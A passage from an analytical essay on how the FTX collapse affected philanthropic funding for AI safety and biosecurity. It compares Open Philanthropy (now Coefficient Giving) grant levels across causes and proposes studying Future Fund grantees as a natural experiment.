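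The next year, governments as well as the public paid much more attention to AI. Britain held an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer convened forums on AI for lawmakers in Washington, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act.

The attention that ChatGPT brought to AI risk affected AI safety funding in two ways. More people wanted to work in the field and competed for grants, which made the shortage after FTX's collapse look worse than the loss of one donor would have. But the attention also brought government jobs and new donors, which made the recovery look easier. Comparing the field before and after November 2022 shows only the combined effect of the collapse and ChatGPT, so a modest change could mean that the collapse did little, or that it did a lot and ChatGPT made up for it.

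Some changes from those months had little or nothing to do with either event. Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, went on leave on 8 March 2023 to work directly on AI safety, and later left for good. Open Philanthropy had been discussing since 2018 how it would run without him, and had spent more than a year preparing for the change. An outsider could easily mistake his departure for fallout from the collapse, which happened four months before his leave began.

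### What happened to biosecurity

Biosecurity, here meaning the prevention of catastrophic pandemics, lost the same donor in the same week, and Open Philanthropy's pause covered it too. But no event like ChatGPT's release then drew sudden public interest to biosecurity, so the field gives a rough idea of how AI safety might have fared without the sudden public interest in AI.

FTX mattered more to biosecurity than to AI safety. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022), in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, reported that the fund had given one and a half times as much to biosecurity as to AI. More than half of the biosecurity money, about $17 million, went to three grants that the fund's own staff had arranged.

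Few other donors were likely to replace FTX's funding for biosecurity work aimed at global catastrophes. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy*, a study done under contract for Open Philanthropy, estimated that philanthropists spend about $1 billion a year on biosecurity, broadly defined. The Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation supply about $700 million of that, mostly for things like vaccines, disease surveillance and basic research on infections. EA funders provide only about 4% of the total. But when a reader asked about work aimed specifically at global catastrophes, the study's author thought that EA funders probably supplied more than 80% of the philanthropic money. Someone who lost FTX's support for work on safeguards against engineered pandemics therefore mostly had to rely on Open Philanthropy, while a vaccine researcher could also apply to Wellcome.

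Here is what Coefficient Giving, as it is now called, has committed to each field since then:

| Year | Biosecurity | AI safety | AI dollars per biosecurity dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $30M | $168M | 5.6 |
| 2025 | $65M | $351M | 5.4 |
| 2026 | over $150M so far | over $1 billion (expected) | about 6.7 or less |

In all of 2024, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest remaining funder, committed about as much to biosecurity as the Future Fund had in its first four months. That March, it described the gap FTX had left in funding for pandemic prevention and AI risk as "sizable". Its AI safety grants that year were many times what the Future Fund had given, but biosecurity funding seems to have taken until 2025 to recover.

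This suggests the collapse could do damage lasting two years or more in a field with no surge of interest to hide it. It is some of the better evidence that FTX's effect on AI safety was larger than the totals show.

The comparison has serious weaknesses, though, because nobody has published a consistent series for biosecurity covering the years before and after the collapse, and the choice of baseline is as much of a problem as it is for AI safety. One rough estimate for 2019 puts EA funding at $41 million for biosecurity and $40 million for AI risk, which makes $30 million in 2024 look like a decline. But by one reader's count, Open Philanthropy had given biosecurity $191 million in total by February 2024. That averages a little over $20 million a year over the eight or nine years it had worked on the subject, which makes 2024 look slightly better than average.

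Biosecurity also had a separate problem, because governments and donors were tired of thinking about pandemics. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, spoke of "COVID fatigue" in government, and other funders left biosecurity at around the same time as FTX. Some of FTX's apparent effect on biosecurity may therefore be due to the end of the pandemic.

The recent figures are even less informative about FTX. Both budgets a little more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, and the same leadership runs both programmes and has been expanding them. By 2025 the AI boom had also begun to affect biosecurity directly, because many people feared that better models would help someone make a dangerous pathogen.

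### Causes that didn't depend on FTX

Open Philanthropy's global health work offers another way to separate the effect of FTX's collapse from that of the markets. Karnofsky did not expect the collapse to affect this work immediately, because FTX's giving focused on longtermist causes. If the funding bar rose there too, FTX can't have been the only cause.

In July 2022, Open Philanthropy wanted each dollar it spent on global health and wellbeing to do 1,100 to 1,200 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. Berger and Oehlsen (2023) reported that it had since raised this bar to slightly over 2,000 times. Open Philanthropy also cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million in 2022 to $100 million a year for the next three years.

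Open Philanthropy's explanation included the fall in its assets and the discovery of better projects within global health. It also cited growing opportunities to reduce catastrophic risks and unspecified "events in the world", which had led it to reconsider how to divide money between causes. This weakens the comparison to some extent, because FTX's failure left good longtermist projects without money, and Open Philanthropy may have taken some of the money for them from global health. If so, the collapse also affected malaria charities, and global health can't be used to estimate what would have happened without it.

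Published grants fell across most EA causes. A reader commenting on the funding data that Jacco compiled calculated that longtermist grants fell 13% between 2022 and 2024, compared with 9% for global health, 23% for animal welfare and 21% for EA movement building. If the FTX collapse had been the main cause, we would expect longtermist grants to have fallen the most, and they didn't. But the data were missing many grants, so a difference of a few percentage points means little.

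### Following the grantees

The collapse also created something close to a natural experiment among the Future Fund's grantees. Some had received their money before November 2022, while others had only been promised it. The same fund had chosen both groups, and because it typically approved regrants within 72 hours, which group a grantee ended up in could depend on when a regrantor filled in a form. A researcher could trace both groups to 2026 and compare how many still work on AI safety, what they have published and whether their organisations survive.

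Comparing grantees who were paid with those who weren't would be the best available test of what losing a grant did to a person or a project. The published totals don't separate paid from unpaid grants, so a researcher would need the bankruptcy records or the grantees' cooperation. The sample would also be small. With about 40 people in each group, a study could reliably detect a fall from 80% to 50% in the share who stayed in the field. Detecting a fall from 80% to 65% would take about 140 in each group, probably more than the Future Fund's AI grants could supply. Adding grantees from other causes would enlarge the sample. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, summarises a 2022 news report on science projects caught up in the collapse, including work on pandemic preparedness and CRISPR-based diagnostics.

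Researchers would need to choose the paid group carefully, because many of those who received money after early August 2022 had to return it. People paid in the spring had less reason to worry about returning the money, but they may have had the most obviously good projects.

Even if done perfectly, this study would miss the wider funding shortage. Grantees who lost FTX's money applied to the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, where they competed with people who had never dealt with FTX. Grantees FTX had paid applied to the same funders when their money ran out. If the shortage hurt everyone equally, the two groups would look the same and the study would find no effect.

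A separate question is whether the field would have been better off if FTX had never existed, and applicants to the Future Fund's open call could help answer it. The fund turned down about 280 applications that its first reviewers had thought promising. Comparing the weakest projects it accepted with the strongest ones it rejected would show whether FTX's money launched work that lasted or mostly drew people into careers the field couldn't support. But only 15 of the open call's 69 grants were for AI, so the comparison would mostly cover other causes.
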